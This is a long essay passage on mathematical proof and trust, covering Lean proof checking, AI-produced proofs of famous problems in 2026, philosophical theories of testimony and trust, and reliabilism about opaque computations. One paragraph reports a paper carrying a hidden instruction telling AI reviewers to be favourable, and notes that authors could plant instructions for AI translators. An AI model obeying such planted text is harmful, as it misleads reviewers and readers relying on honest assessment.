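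Mathematicians accept the four colour theorem and the classification of finite simple groups as proved, but they don't accept a Miller–Rabin result as a proof, even though it may be less likely to be wrong. Tanswell and Berg conclude that reliability alone doesn't make something a mathematical justification. It is less clear whether transferability does, because an expert could in principle be convinced by each step of the four colour calculation, but no expert can consider them all.

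### What a proof assistant checks

Proof assistants check formal proofs step by step, and mathematicians use Lean more than any other. In Lean, a proof of "if P, then Q" is a function that turns any proof of P into a proof of Q. Using modus ponens means applying that function to a proof of P. Lean checks a proof by making sure that each function receives the kind of input it requires. Freer and Subramanian (2026) explain in *Lean* that a small trusted program, the kernel, does this checking, so nobody has to trust the person or program that wrote the proof.

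The comparison with memory in Burge's argument fails if a language model merely states that a theorem is true, because nobody can say what reasoning it has carried out on the user's behalf. But if the model also writes a Lean proof, people can understand how the kernel checks each line, so they may be entitled to accept the kernel's result however the model found the proof.

The kernel itself can contain mistakes. In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an invalid disproof of the Collatz conjecture, produced with AI assistance, which Lean accepted. It exploited a kernel bug that would have allowed a proof of any statement. skybrian's *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576* quotes the developers as saying that they released a fix an hour after receiving the report. One of the independent checkers for Lean proofs, nanoda, did not have this bug. But according to the release notes of Lean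 (2026), Kumar could combine the kernel bug with a separate bug in nanoda to get a false proof past both. A second checker therefore protects better against accidents than against a person or AI system searching for weaknesses.

A proof checker can also accept a false proof when its kernel has no fault. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a short file that Lean marked as correct. The file took a tiny slice of a text at an enormous position. By Lean's logical definition the slice was empty, but the compiled code returned the whole text. The file used both results to prove that an empty text equals a non-empty one, a contradiction from which anything follows. This required an added axiom that the compiler's answers are correct. A user who had Lean list the axioms behind the theorem would have seen it next to the three standard ones.

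The kernel also can't check whether a formal statement means what its author intended. Xena Project's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem in which aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for any natural numbers a, b, c and n with n at least 3. This is false, although it looks right, because Lean counts 0 as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Someone would soon notice this mistake, because nobody can prove a false statement. A mistake that makes the statement too easy to prove is more dangerous. If a typing error required n to be both above and below 3, Lean would accept a one-line proof, since no number meets that condition.

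Statements can also depend on long chains of definitions. The company Axiom has produced a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, whose statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions written by an AI system. Xena Project reports having met nobody who claimed to have checked them all carefully, and regards the existence of the proof as the best evidence that the statement is right. The proof is good evidence against many possible mistakes. If the definition of one group were wrong, the real group would probably be missing from the list, and the theorem would be false. But if a definition let in too many groups, the theorem would be true but weaker than the classification.

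*The Footprint Moved*, from the website Artificial Wasteland, suggests that the most common problem is a mismatch between the claim and the formal statement. The site's owners checked 26 of their own Lean files using four questions from Xena Project: whether the formal statement matches the claim, whether the code compiles, which axioms it uses and whether a second kernel also accepts the proof. Six kernels accepted all 26 files, but 13 statements on the site's pages claimed more than the files proved.

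### Tanswell and Berg's doubts

Tanswell and Berg argue that proofs by language models can't give the kind of justification that human proofs do, however reliable the models become. Their first argument adapts Kripke's problem about plus and quus. A model learns from finitely many examples, which always fit more than one concept. It might have learned a version of addition in which 2 + 2 is 5 on the 1,389th line of a proof and 4 everywhere else. No record of correct answers rules this out, so the user's confidence is only probabilistic, as it is after a Miller–Rabin primality test.

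People also learn addition from finitely many examples. Tanswell and Berg answer that people share a biology and a culture, and that long experience shows they rarely diverge, whereas language models behave in strange and unpredictable ways. But this answer relies on the models' record, which the argument was supposed to make irrelevant. If years of agreement are a reason to trust human colleagues, years of agreement with a model should be some reason to trust it too. A model with a deviant concept also has to use it somewhere, and if it writes 2 + 2 = 5 on line 1,389, Lean will reject that line.

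Their second argument is that a language model's proofs are hard for people to check. The writer Cory Doctorow calls a person with a machine's help a centaur, and a person who only watches for a machine's errors a reverse centaur, like a driver supervising a car's autopilot. Mathematicians who read a colleague's proof often look at the overall idea and rely on their sense of where people make mistakes. A language model can make mistakes anywhere, even in routine passages that any competent mathematician would get right, and it writes in the confident style of an expert. As its errors become rarer, readers find it harder to stay alert.

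This is plausible, though Tanswell and Berg grant that the claim about people's poor error detection is too general to test directly. They also cite eye-tracking studies suggesting that mathematicians do read proofs line by line. And when errors are rarer, readers can catch a smaller share of them and still miss fewer overall. If one proof in ten is wrong and readers catch 80% of the bad ones, they miss 20 bad proofs in every 1,000. If one in 1,000 is wrong and tired readers catch 40% of the bad ones, they miss fewer than one in every 1,000 proofs.

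An obvious remedy is automatic formalisation, in which a language model translates an ordinary proof into Lean and the kernel checks the result. Tanswell and Berg reply that the translator is itself a language model. It may spoil a good proof, so that Lean rejects it, or it may make the theorem trivial or add an extra assumption, so that Lean accepts it. A dishonest author could also hide instructions to the translator in a paper. Retraction Watch's *‘Give this paper a good review’* reports a similar case in peer review, in which a published biomechanics paper contained a concealed instruction telling AI reviewers to be favourable. People could check the translation, but that would make them reverse centaurs again.

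Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, distinguish two tasks that are easy to confuse. One is to find any Lean proof of a theorem whose statement people have already translated correctly. The other is to translate the written proof faithfully, step by step. Suppose a student argues that 8,191 is prime because it is 2¹³ − 1 and 13 is prime. The argument is invalid, since 11 is prime but 2¹¹ − 1 = 2,047 = 23 × 89 is not. A model asked to formalise the argument could use trial division instead without saying so. Lean would accept that proof, which shows that 8,191 is prime but not that the student's argument is valid.

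They found this kind of mismatch between the Lean proof and the written one in OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. They also prove that resolving the ambiguities in mathematical prose is, in general, harder than the halting problem. Like the halting theorem, this result limits only methods that must work in every case, so a mathematician can still read one theorem and check that its Lean version means the same. For a reader who only wants to know whether the theorem is true, that check is enough, and most of Tanswell and Berg's doubts about translating the proof no longer matter.

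### The machine-written mathematics of 2026

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, reporting progress on 372 mathematical problems. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that OpenAI withdrew the three because a sign error had invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two depended on. OpenAI also revised 14 more, repairing proofs and correcting statements. In Habgood-Coote and Tanswell's terms, the repaired proofs were fixable, but nobody had an easy repair for the three withdrawn manuscripts.

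Xena Project reports that about 45% of the manuscripts came with Lean code. None of the three withdrawn manuscripts did. We would expect this if Lean catches such errors, but three cases are too few to show that it does. We also can't estimate an error rate from them, because they are only the cases that came to light in a day. The mathematician Alex Townsend told Retraction Watch that he expects more cases.

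A sign error is also a very common human mistake, so it is weak evidence that models go wrong in alien ways. The evidence that their proofs are hard to check is stronger. theHigherGeometer (2026) quotes a commentator who said that most or all of the papers were hard to read, even for experts. The commentator adds that someone asked Claude, Anthropic's model, to rewrite one and got a better version, so at least some of the difficulty was in the writing.

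Tanswell and Berg described automatic formalisation as continuously improving but still nowhere near what its advocates dreamed of. Less than a year later, *Lean for the working mathematician* (Taylor, 2026) offered instructions that any mathematician with a subscription to a leading model can use to verify their own papers. Anthropic produced a complete Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, 13 million lines long. When the Xena Project's author tried to compile it, his computer ran out of memory, so Anthropic lent him a machine with 96 processor cores. Confirming such a result independently requires suitable hardware as well as mathematical skill.

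Code still doesn't always prove what the paper claims. Of the 290 OpenAI theorems with Lean code, Xena Project found around 38 whose code does not state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's conjecture, a problem in algebra open since 1960, but its code instead proves a corollary from the same paper. OpenAI had never claimed that the code proved the main theorem, but a reader who saw only that the paper came with Lean code could easily have assumed it did.

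OpenAI's work on four-dimensional spheres shows why it matters exactly which statement a computer has checked. The smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture implies that no space has the overall shape of a four-dimensional sphere but a different smooth structure. In December 2026 OpenAI released six papers about such spaces, together with a Lean proof. GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* (2026) explains that the checked proof establishes one counterexample, which is enough to refute the conjecture. The papers also state that there are infinitely many such spaces, but anyone who believes this relies on the written argument.

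Anthropic's solution of the invariant subspace problem, also from December 2026, is the clearest challenge to Tanswell and Berg. An operator is a rule that transforms vectors linearly, as a rotation does. A rotation of ordinary space about an axis moves no point off that axis, so the axis is an invariant subspace. Mathematicians had asked for decades whether every bounded operator on a separable, infinite-dimensional complex Hilbert space (a space with lengths and angles) has a closed invariant subspace other than zero and the whole space. Claude proved that the answer is no by constructing an operator without one. Antipov (2026) reports in *5 страниц против столетия исследований* that the paper is five pages long and that the machine check succeeded.

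In *GCY's audit of the claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (2026), Go Check Yourself independently rebuilt the Lean code, ran it through three kernels and found that the proof used only the three standard axioms. The auditors also checked that the formal statement concerned Hilbert spaces. Mathematicians already had counterexamples for the broader class of Banach spaces, so a proof about those would have settled nothing new.

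Anthropic's researchers had read the argument and confirmed it too. The kernel is very unlikely to miss a subtle slip that human readers might miss, but it can't notice that someone has mislabelled a Banach space as a Hilbert space, as a specialist can. Tanswell and Berg allow that a proof is a proof if people can check it, but call this largely a mirage for proofs of any considerable complexity. Here a model settled a famous problem in five pages that specialists can read, so people can check at least some such proofs.

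### Knowing that a theorem is true

In November 2026, Claude produced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about the distribution of the primes. According to Novaknown's *Machines Verify Claude's Riemann Hypothesis Proof That No Human Has Read* (2026), the proof takes up 17.4 million lines of Lean, and six checkers accept it. The hypothesis itself takes only a few lines to state, so mathematicians can check what Claude proved without being able to follow the proof.

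A mathematician who has checked the statement, and knows that six programs accept the proof, has excellent grounds for believing the Riemann hypothesis. Tymoczko would call her knowledge a posteriori, while Burge's argument suggests that it could be a priori if she understands what the checkers do. Neither view gives her a reason to doubt the theorem. In 1976 Lowell Schoenfeld showed that if the hypothesis is true, the number of primes up to x stays within a certain small distance of a standard estimate, so she can now conclude by modus ponens that it does.

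She doesn't understand why the hypothesis is true. The difference between knowing that something is true and understanding why is easier to see with smaller numbers. Someone who has multiplied 23 by 89 knows that 2¹¹ − 1 isn't prime, but that doesn't help them work out whether 2²³ − 1, which is 8,388,607, is prime. Someone who understands why any prime factor of 2ᵖ − 1 must leave remainder 1 on division by 2p knows which numbers to try. Here 2p is 46, so the first candidate is 47, which is a factor because 8,388,607 = 47 × 178,481.

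Computers didn't create this gap, since many traditional proofs don't explain their theorems either, as Tanswell and Berg point out. More than two decades after Appel and Haken's proof, Thomas's *An Update on the Four-Color Theorem* presented a newer one and still described the theorem as "not yet fully understood". People can also check a proof without fully understanding it. According to slides from Lean (2026), Johan Commelin's team verified a difficult proof by Peter Scholze, who had lingering doubts about it. The team used Lean as a guide to simplify the proof without fully understanding it.

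Scholze had at least written the argument himself, whereas nobody can yet explain the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Angjelin Hila's *The Twin LLM-Induced Problem* (Research Communities by Springer Nature, 2026) describes Lean-certified AI proofs as the sharpest case of knowledge that people can use without needing to understand it. The commentator quoted by theHigherGeometer expects people to read the new proofs and write clearer versions, but thinks this will take time.

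Until then, mathematicians will find some questions hard to answer, such as whether the proof's method also works for a more general form of the Riemann hypothesis. In 1976 Gary Miller showed that if that form is true, one version of the test that passed 2,047 can prove that a number is prime without random choices. Mathematicians could judge whether the method extends that far if they understood Claude's proof, but they can't tell just from knowing that the checkers accepted 17.4 million lines.

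## From 1979: how trust in people differs from reliance

Most people who believe the four colour theorem have never seen any of its proof. They believe it because mathematicians say it is true. The British philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe thought philosophers had neglected beliefs of this kind, and in 1979 she published an essay about them, *What Is It to Believe Someone?* Philosophers have since argued about whether a person's word is a special kind of reason for belief and what turns reliance on a person into trust.

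### Believing a person

Anscombe distinguished believing what someone says from believing the person who says it. Suppose you know that Ben wants to mislead you about whether 2,047 is prime, and that he is mistaken about the answer, but you don't know which answer he believes. He tells you that it isn't prime. Since he is saying the opposite of what he thinks, and what he thinks is false, you conclude that 2,047 isn't prime. You believe Ben's statement because he made it, but you don't believe Ben. Anscombe said that in a case like this, you could be said to believe the speaker only in a comical sense.

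For Anscombe, to believe someone is to trust them for the truth. A teacher who proves a theorem usually hopes instead that the students will see for themselves that it is true. People can feel insulted when others don't believe them, as Anscombe also noted, but checking a thermometer against another one doesn't insult it.

### An assurance or more evidence?

Richard Moran developed Anscombe's distinction in *Getting Told and Being Believed* (2005). He argues that someone who openly tells you something takes responsibility for its truth, and that this is what makes their words a reason to believe it. On his view, the speaker's assurance is a different kind of reason from ordinary evidence.

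One of his arguments compares speech with planted evidence. A detective will stop relying on a footprint if she learns that someone left it to make her draw a particular conclusion. Speakers also deliberately try to get us to believe something, but we don't usually discount their words for that reason. If Sang-Hee mumbled in her sleep that the store closes early, her housemate might treat it as a clue, but she wouldn't have told him anything.

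The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* gives an example from Kant. If I pack a suitcase in front of you with no plan to leave, I give you misleading evidence that I am going away. But I haven't invited you to believe me, which I would have done by saying "I am leaving town". Edward Hinchman argues similarly in *Telling as Inviting to Trust* (2005) that a hearer who accepts such an invitation can become entitled to a belief without deriving that entitlement from evidence.

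The opposing view, which goes back to David Hume, is that testimony is one more kind of evidence. Faulkner explains in *Testimony and Trust* that on this view a hearer needs to be justified in thinking that the statement is probably true, given that the speaker made it. This is trust in the sense that we trust ice to hold our weight, and if the ice breaks we may be disappointed but haven't been betrayed. Faulkner calls it predictive trust, which is reliance together with a belief that things will turn out as expected.

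Peter Graham defends the evidence view in a review of Moran's later book, *The Exchange of Words*, for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews. When Sang-Hee, awake this time, tells him that the store closes early, he believes her and changes his plans. An assurance can be evidence because people who vouch for a statement usually have some reason to get it right. Sang-Hee's assurance therefore makes it more likely that the store closes early.

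A stranger who overhears Sang-Hee has much the same reason to hurry to the store, although she gave the stranger no assurance. Jennifer Lackey has used eavesdroppers to argue against views like Moran's. But if the store turns out to be open late, only the person Sang-Hee was talking to can complain that she told him otherwise. He can also refer anyone who challenges his belief to her for her reasons. So the assurance seems to give him a claim on her that the stranger lacks, but no better grounds for thinking the statement is true. Moran himself accepts that an assurance from someone who doesn't know what they are talking about isn't a good reason to believe what they say.

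*Understanding that We're Getting Told*, a response to Moran, keeps his claim that telling isn't giving evidence, but adds that listeners need evidence to work out what a speaker is assuring them of. It discusses a suspect who told police to give him "a lawyer dog". A justice of the Louisiana Supreme Court concluded in 2017 that this was too ambiguous to count as asking for a lawyer, but most people who know the slang use of "dog" would understand the request at once.

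### An experiment with 99 authors

Both views assume that the speaker has grounds for the statement. Hardwig argued that in modern research there may be no one person who has them all. His example is a physics experiment at Stanford, published in 1983 by 99 authors. They sent a beam of high-energy photons into a chamber of liquid hydrogen and photographed the tracks of the resulting particles, looking for short-lived ones called charmed particles.

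William Bugg, one of the authors, described the work to Hardwig. Building and improving the equipment took about 50 person-years, and collecting the data took perhaps 50 more. Five groups in different places then divided up more than two million photographs, measured 300,000 interesting events and found 47 that involved charmed particles. One group spent about 60 person-years analysing roughly a third of the data. Many of the authors wouldn't know how the team had arrived at a given number in the article. Nobody could have repeated the work alone, and Bugg expected better methods to supersede the result within three years.

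Hardwig represents this kind of research as a chain, where each letter from m to p stands for a statement:

- A knows that m.
- B knows that n.
- C knows that A knows that m, and that if m, then o.
- D knows that B knows that n, that C knows that o, and that if n and o, then p.
- E knows that D knows that p.

For example, m might be that the cameras can show very short tracks, and o that the 47 events are genuine. n could be the number of photons that entered the chamber, and p the rate at which they produce charmed particles. C and D each apply modus ponens to premises they have accepted from other people. E accepts the conclusion without having seen any of the evidence.

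Hardwig thinks we can describe this in two ways. We can say that E knows p vicariously, without having the evidence and perhaps without fully understanding p, or that only the group knows p. In 1985 he suggested that philosophers might find the second easier to accept, because it keeps the idea that a knower must have the evidence. But a doctor can't leave prescribing to a research community, so we still need to explain how one person can reasonably believe the community's results and act on them.

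His explanation is that B can have good reasons to believe p by having good reasons to believe that A has good reasons to believe p. He denies that B's reasons are evidence for p itself. If A has proved a theorem, the proof gets no stronger when B hears about it. That is true, but hearing about the proof can still justify B in being more confident in the theorem, so B does have evidence in the ordinary sense.

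Miller and Freiman, in *Trust and Distributed Epistemic Labour*, report that critics such as Jonathan Adler, Elizabeth Fricker and Alvin Goldman think evidence about other people is normally enough on its own. Hearers can often find other people who confirm what they were told, and can look into an expert's sincerity, competence and record of successful predictions. If these critics are right, nobody has to trust experts blindly.

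Boaz Miller has defended Hardwig with a pair of cases. In both, a scientist accepts a colleague's true claim and has the same evidence that the colleague is trustworthy, but the colleague's data are sound in the first case and defective in the second. The scientist gains knowledge only in the first, although nothing in his own mind distinguishes the two. Miller concludes that the colleague has part of the evidence that justifies the scientist's belief.

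This doesn't quite follow. Someone who reads the right temperature from a broken thermometer doesn't know the temperature, while someone with the same evidence and a working thermometer does. But it would be odd to conclude that the working thermometer has evidence. Miller's cases still show that whether we know something can depend on work we haven't seen.

The critics' checks are also harder to carry out on a long chain, because E may think highly of D without ever having heard of A. Even if A, B, C and D each have only a 5% chance of having made a mistake, independently of one another, the chance that none of them has made one is 0.95⁴, or about 81%.

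Hardwig therefore puts much weight on character. Experts can test a colleague's argument even if they suspect the colleague of bias, but a layperson who can't test it has to care much more about whether the expert is honest. Miller and Freiman report that in a second paper, from 1991, Hardwig argued that institutions often fail to punish fraud, or punish it ineffectively. If he is right, the threat of punishment can't be counted on to keep scientists honest the way an audit keeps a careless tax adviser in line, so scientists can't simply rely on one another as the adviser's client relies on him.

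### Goodwill

Annette Baier's 1986 paper *Trust and Antitrust* gave philosophers their usual way of distinguishing trust from reliance. Her example was Kant, who took his walks so regularly that his neighbours could use him as a clock. Baier remarked that they might have been disappointed if he had slept in one day, but that he wouldn't have betrayed them. On her account, trusting someone means relying on their goodwill towards you.

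This explains why the audited adviser's client can rely on him without trusting him. Because of the audits, she doesn't need to assume that he wishes her well.

Other cases count against Baier's account. Nguyen, in *Trust as an Unquestioning Attitude*, cites Onora O'Neill's observation that you can trust a doctor because of her professionalism, without expecting any goodwill. Richard Holton pointed out that you can also rely on someone's goodwill without trusting them, as a confidence trickster may do with his victim.

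Karen Jones amended the account in 1996. She argued that trusting someone means being optimistic about their goodwill and competence in some area, and expecting them to respond favourably to the thought that you are counting on them. This optimism is partly a feeling, which helps explain why trust can resist evidence. For example, people who trust a friend accused of theft tend to look for an innocent explanation.

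Jones's account also gives the right answer about the adviser, who takes care because of the audit and not because his client is counting on him. But it doesn't clearly deal with the trickster. Suppose he tells a stranger that he has lost his wallet and needs the fare home. He is optimistic about her kindness, and he expects her to help because he seems to be counting on her. Jones later emphasized responsiveness instead of goodwill. In 2012 she wrote that a trustworthy person treats the fact that others are counting on her as a reason to do what they are counting on her to do. A conscientious doctor can do this without feeling affection for her patients.

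### Readiness to feel betrayed

Holton proposed in 1994 that trust differs from reliance in that when we trust someone, we are ready to feel betrayed if they let us down and grateful if they don't. We rely on them from what he called the participant stance, in which we treat people as responsible for what they do. If a mistake got past the audit, the client might curse her bad luck, but she would have no reason to feel betrayed by the adviser if she had never expected him to care about accuracy.

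Holton's best-known case is the trust fall, in which someone lets themselves fall backwards into other people's arms. He argued that the person can decide to do this without first believing that the others will catch them. Similarly, a shopkeeper might decide to trust a new employee with the till although he was recently convicted of theft. Her trust might even encourage him to be honest.

If Holton is right, trust can be reasonable without being a ground for belief. The shopkeeper may have good reasons for giving the man a chance, but her decision to trust him isn't evidence that the money is safe. E, at the end of Hardwig's chain, can't reasonably believe the physicists' result on the basis of such a decision alone.

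Nguyen objects that the trust fall is an unusual case, because people do it to learn to trust one another. Another problem is that readiness to feel betrayed doesn't explain when the feeling is appropriate. An eccentric neighbour of Kant's might have felt betrayed when Kant missed his walk, but Kant hadn't wronged anyone.

### Belief in a commitment

Katherine Hawley tried to explain this difference in *Trust, Distrust and Commitment* (2014). On her account, you trust someone to do something when you believe they have a commitment to do it and you rely on them to keep it. Kant had made no commitment to his neighbours, so they could only rely on him. If he had promised to knock on their doors at five each day, they could have trusted him to do it.

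She also distinguishes distrust from the absence of trust. I don't trust my colleagues to buy me champagne tomorrow, but I don't distrust them either, because they never committed to buying it. I distrust someone when I think they have a commitment but I don't rely on them to keep it.

The audited adviser is a harder case for Hawley than for Baier or Jones. The adviser has a professional commitment to prepare accurate returns. His client knows this and relies on him to prepare them, so she seems to meet Hawley's conditions for trust. One could add the condition that she must expect him to keep the commitment because he made it, not because of the audit. But then his motives would matter, and one attraction of Hawley's account was that it didn't seem to require a particular motive.

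*Telling*, a chapter of Hawley's later book on trustworthiness, applies the idea of commitment to speech. On this view, someone who asserts something promises to say what is true, not just to be sincere, and keeps or breaks that promise by making the assertion. Mersenne may have been sincere about 2⁶⁷ − 1, but on this view he broke a promise to his readers.

### Trusting a rope

On all these accounts, we can trust only people, or at least things with intentions or commitments, such as companies and governments. Nguyen thinks we can also have a form of trust in objects. He defines trusting something to do a job as having "an attitude of not questioning" that it will do it.

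Someone with this attitude is disposed to accept immediately that the thing will do its job and to resist reconsidering whether it will, though strong enough reasons can overcome that resistance. A psychologist who studies how memory fails can trust her own memory in this sense, as long as she doesn't question her memory of what she ate for breakfast.

Nguyen's main example is rock climbing. A beginner halfway up a wall may know that modern ropes almost never break and still worry about hers. She relies on the rope with her life but doesn't yet trust it. In one training method, climbers jump off repeatedly from just above their last anchor until falling bores them. An experienced climber no longer thinks about the rope and can concentrate on the climb.

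Nguyen also describes being in a head-on collision. Afterwards he relied on other drivers as much as before and thought no worse of their goodwill, but he couldn't stop being suspicious of them. Baier's and Hawley's accounts don't easily explain what he had lost, because his beliefs about the drivers hadn't changed. Nor do they easily explain the trust of his toddler, who eats whatever Nguyen gives him without thinking about his father's commitments. In *Hinge trust*, Coliva (2025) also treats trust as basic, arguing that it comes before distrust and is fundamental to learning from testimony.

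Nguyen answers the objection that a rope can't betray anyone by noting that people do speak of betrayal by things that aren't agents. One earthquake survivor wrote about "being betrayed by the ground underneath you". People say the same of their own memory when it starts to fail. No promise was broken, but they had built their memory into the way they think and act. He suggests that we do something similar with ropes, phones and shared shopping lists, so that when one fails, it feels as if part of ourselves has failed.

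This describes the feeling well but doesn't fully fit his definition. He says he wouldn't feel betrayed if his bookshelf collapsed, only deeply annoyed. Yet most people never question whether their shelves will hold, and would resist starting to, so by his definition they trust their shelves. The unquestioning attitude alone therefore can't explain the feeling of betrayal. That feeling depends on how closely we have built the thing into what we do, which the definition doesn't mention.

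Nguyen's account also differs on the adviser. If years of clean audits lead the client to stop thinking about her tax returns, she trusts him in Nguyen's sense, even if she despises him. Nguyen can accept this because he offers the unquestioning attitude as one form of trust among others. But trusting a source in this way doesn't require believing that it is honest, or even that it has a mind.

### What a trusted party would need

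People can trust someone who doesn't deserve it, such as a swindler they believe means well. A person, an organisation or a machine would have to meet the conditions below for trust in it to be well placed. Every account also requires it to be good enough at the task in question, but none requires the infallibility that formal trust assumes.

- Moran: it can take responsibility for the truth of what it tells people, and it knows what it is talking about.
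- The evidence view: its statements are probably true, given that it made them. It needs no intentions of its own.
- Baier: it has goodwill towards those who rely on it.
- Jones: it can recognise that someone is counting on it, and it treats this as a reason to do what they need. In her 1996 version it must also have goodwill.
- Holton: it is responsible for what it does, so that gratitude and a sense of betrayal are appropriate reactions to it.
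- Hawley: it can make commitments, has made one to do the thing in question, and keeps it.
- Nguyen: it works dependably enough that people can reasonably stop questioning it and build it into what they do. A rope can meet this condition.

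## From 2004: whether a good record justifies belief in a process nobody can follow

A climber can trust her rope because ropes of that kind almost never break and because engineers know why they hold. With many computer processes, we have only the first kind of reason. They have given good results so far, but nobody can follow the steps that lead to the next one. The philosopher of science Paul Humphreys raised this problem in *Extending Ourselves* (2004) when writing about computer simulations, which work out how something such as a star cluster or an economy will develop by solving equations in a very large number of small steps.

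### Two degrees of opacity

Humphreys called a process epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if the person doesn't then know every element of the process that bears on whether its result deserves belief. The ten-line program that tests for primes is opaque to a customer who has never seen the code, but the customer could learn to read it in an afternoon, and it would then no longer be opaque to them. In 2009 Humphreys added a stronger condition, calling a process essentially opaque to people if their nature makes it impossible for them to know all its relevant elements. The computation that showed 2¹³⁶²⁷⁹⁸⁴¹ − 1 to be prime is essentially opaque to everyone, because nobody lives long enough to go through it.

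*Grounds for Trust* (Durán and Formanek, 2018) takes "impossible" to mean impossible for creatures with limited time and memory. The word can't mean logically impossible here, since someone could follow a trillion steps without contradiction. The paper treats the relevant elements as the steps of an argument for the result. A person may be unable to access some steps, perhaps because the machine discards them too quickly, or may have them all but be unable to check them.

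Julian Newman has objected that opacity is a symptom of bad software engineering, since programmers can find and correct the errors in well-organised code. Durán and Formanek reply that good engineering also creates some opacity. Programmers deliberately hide details from one another, so that someone can use a routine for sorting a list without knowing how it works or how the hardware stores the numbers. Humphreys himself thought people should stop demanding to follow every step, but he left open what should replace that demand. The lecture slides *In defense of reliabilist epistemology* quote his conclusion that "we must abandon the insistence on epistemic transparency for computational science".

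Neural networks pose a difficulty that simulations don't. *Instruments, agents, and artificial intelligence* (Duede 2022) explains that scientists who can't check a simulation's steps still know which equations it solves and why the method works. They can inspect every number in a trained network, but they can't say what general rule the numbers amount to. Burge's comparison between a computer and memory fails for the same reason.

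### Computational reliabilism

Durán and Pozzi (2025), in *Trust and Trustworthiness in AI*, describe two rival ways to establish that an opaque system is reliable. One is to make the system more transparent. The other, computational reliabilism, is to look for evidence outside the system. It adapts the reliabilism that Alvin Goldman proposed in 1979, on which a belief is justified if it comes from a process that mostly yields true beliefs. In Durán and Formanek's version, a person's belief about a simulation's results is justified if it comes from a reliable simulation, even if the person doesn't follow the simulation's steps.

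On Goldman's theory, the process only has to be reliable, and nobody needs a reason to think that it is. This doesn't help scientists who are deciding whether to believe a result, because they have to find out whether the process is reliable. Durán and Formanek therefore ask for reasons, which can come from four sources:

- Verification and validation. Verification checks that the program correctly solves the equations it is meant to solve, and validation compares its results with measurements.
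- Robustness analysis. Researchers build several different models and see whether they agree. If they do, the result is less likely to come from a quirk of one model.
- A history of successful and unsuccessful implementations. Programmers keep methods that have worked and drop those that have failed.
- Expert knowledge. This is the judgement of people who understand the subject and the program. Durán and Formanek regard it as a weak source on its own, because experts can be idiosyncratic.

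Durán and Jongsma (2021) apply the theory to medicine in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?* One of their examples is an algorithm that predicts whether a premature baby will develop late-onset sepsis, a life-threatening infection. Suppose a hospital wants to use such a system. Its engineers can verify the code on problems with known solutions and validate the system on the records of babies who weren't in the training data. They can train several networks of different designs and check whether the networks flag the same babies. They can also find out how similar systems have done elsewhere, and ask specialists whether the measurements the system uses are plausibly related to infection. If all this goes well, a doctor can be justified in believing the system's output without knowing why it flagged a particular baby.

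The doctor still has to be careful about what she believes. Suppose 50 of every 1,000 babies develop the infection, and the system is right about 90% of those who do and 90% of those who don't.

| System's output | Babies who develop sepsis | Babies who don't | Share of these outputs that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 45 | 95 | 32% |
| No alert | 5 | 855 | 99% |

The system classifies 900 of every 1,000 babies correctly, yet two out of three alerts are false. A doctor who believes a baby is healthy because there was no alert is using a very reliable process. If she concludes from an alert that a baby will develop sepsis, she is using a process that is usually wrong. After an alert, she should believe only that the baby's risk has risen from 5% to about 32%.

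Even with this justified belief, she still has to decide what to do. Durán and Jongsma point out that some doctors would put safety first by giving antibiotics at once, while others would wait for symptoms because antibiotics have side effects. With these figures, treating at once gives 95 babies drugs they don't need, and waiting delays treatment for 45 who do need them. Choosing between the policies requires weighing these harms against each other, and a reliable prediction isn't enough for that. *Why Reliabilism Is Not Enough* argues similarly that where using a model needs a moral justification, people must build dependable human procedures around its outputs.

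Users could instead ask for an explanation of each alert. A second program might show, for instance, which parts of a photograph of a mole led a network to classify it as cancer. Durán and Jongsma object that users then need a reason to believe the second program, which may be as opaque as the first. This is a good reason not to treat such explanations as a complete solution, but they can still be useful. Durán and Jongsma themselves count transparency as a further indicator of reliability.

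### Revisions to the theory

A network can be highly accurate and still reach a conclusion that hardly anyone should accept. *Beyond transparency* (Durán 2025) discusses a network that Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained in 2016 to sort more than 1,850 ID photos into criminals and non-criminals. It scored 0.954 out of 1 on a standard test. Durán takes this to mean that the network was right about 95% of the time, but the score is actually the chance that it ranks a random photo from one group above a random photo from the other. When Wu and Zhang assigned the labels at random and retrained the network, its accuracy fell to 48%, which suggests that it had originally found a real difference between the two sets of photos.

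Durán denies that this justifies believing from someone's face that they are a criminal. Crime depends on laws and social conditions, and the network isn't based on what researchers know about these. He therefore now sorts the indicators into three types. The first covers technical performance, the second how well the system incorporates established science, and the third what happens when other scientists test and debate its results. For example, BenevolentAI's system picked out an arthritis drug, baricitinib, as a treatment for COVID-19. Other researchers then warned that the drug could weaken some patients' defences against viruses, and their criticism helped establish which patients it was suitable for.

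A strict reliabilist might think the second type unnecessary. Durán doubts that Wu and Zhang's network would do as well on a larger and more varied set of faces, and if it wouldn't, it is unreliable. If it kept classifying new faces correctly, Goldman's theory would seem to count the resulting beliefs as justified. To deny this, Durán must hold that justification depends on more than how often the process produces true beliefs.

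Schmidt and Blatt (2026) revise the theory differently in *Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results*. They argue that the reliable process has to include the user, since a belief results from someone interpreting an output. Their main example is a rescue robot that helps police officers search places such as a suspected bomb laboratory. If its screen shows "door, 100%", a new user may feel certain there is a door, while someone who knows the system's limits will be more careful. The same output can therefore be part of a reliable process for one user and an unreliable one for another.

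They also argue that a process needs a higher rate of true beliefs to count as reliable when mistakes would do more harm. An error rate acceptable for finding doors may be far too high for finding radiation. Most users can't assess these rates themselves, so Schmidt and Blatt want independent certifiers to do it, using information from the developers about the main design choices and expected problems.

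### Where a record can mislead

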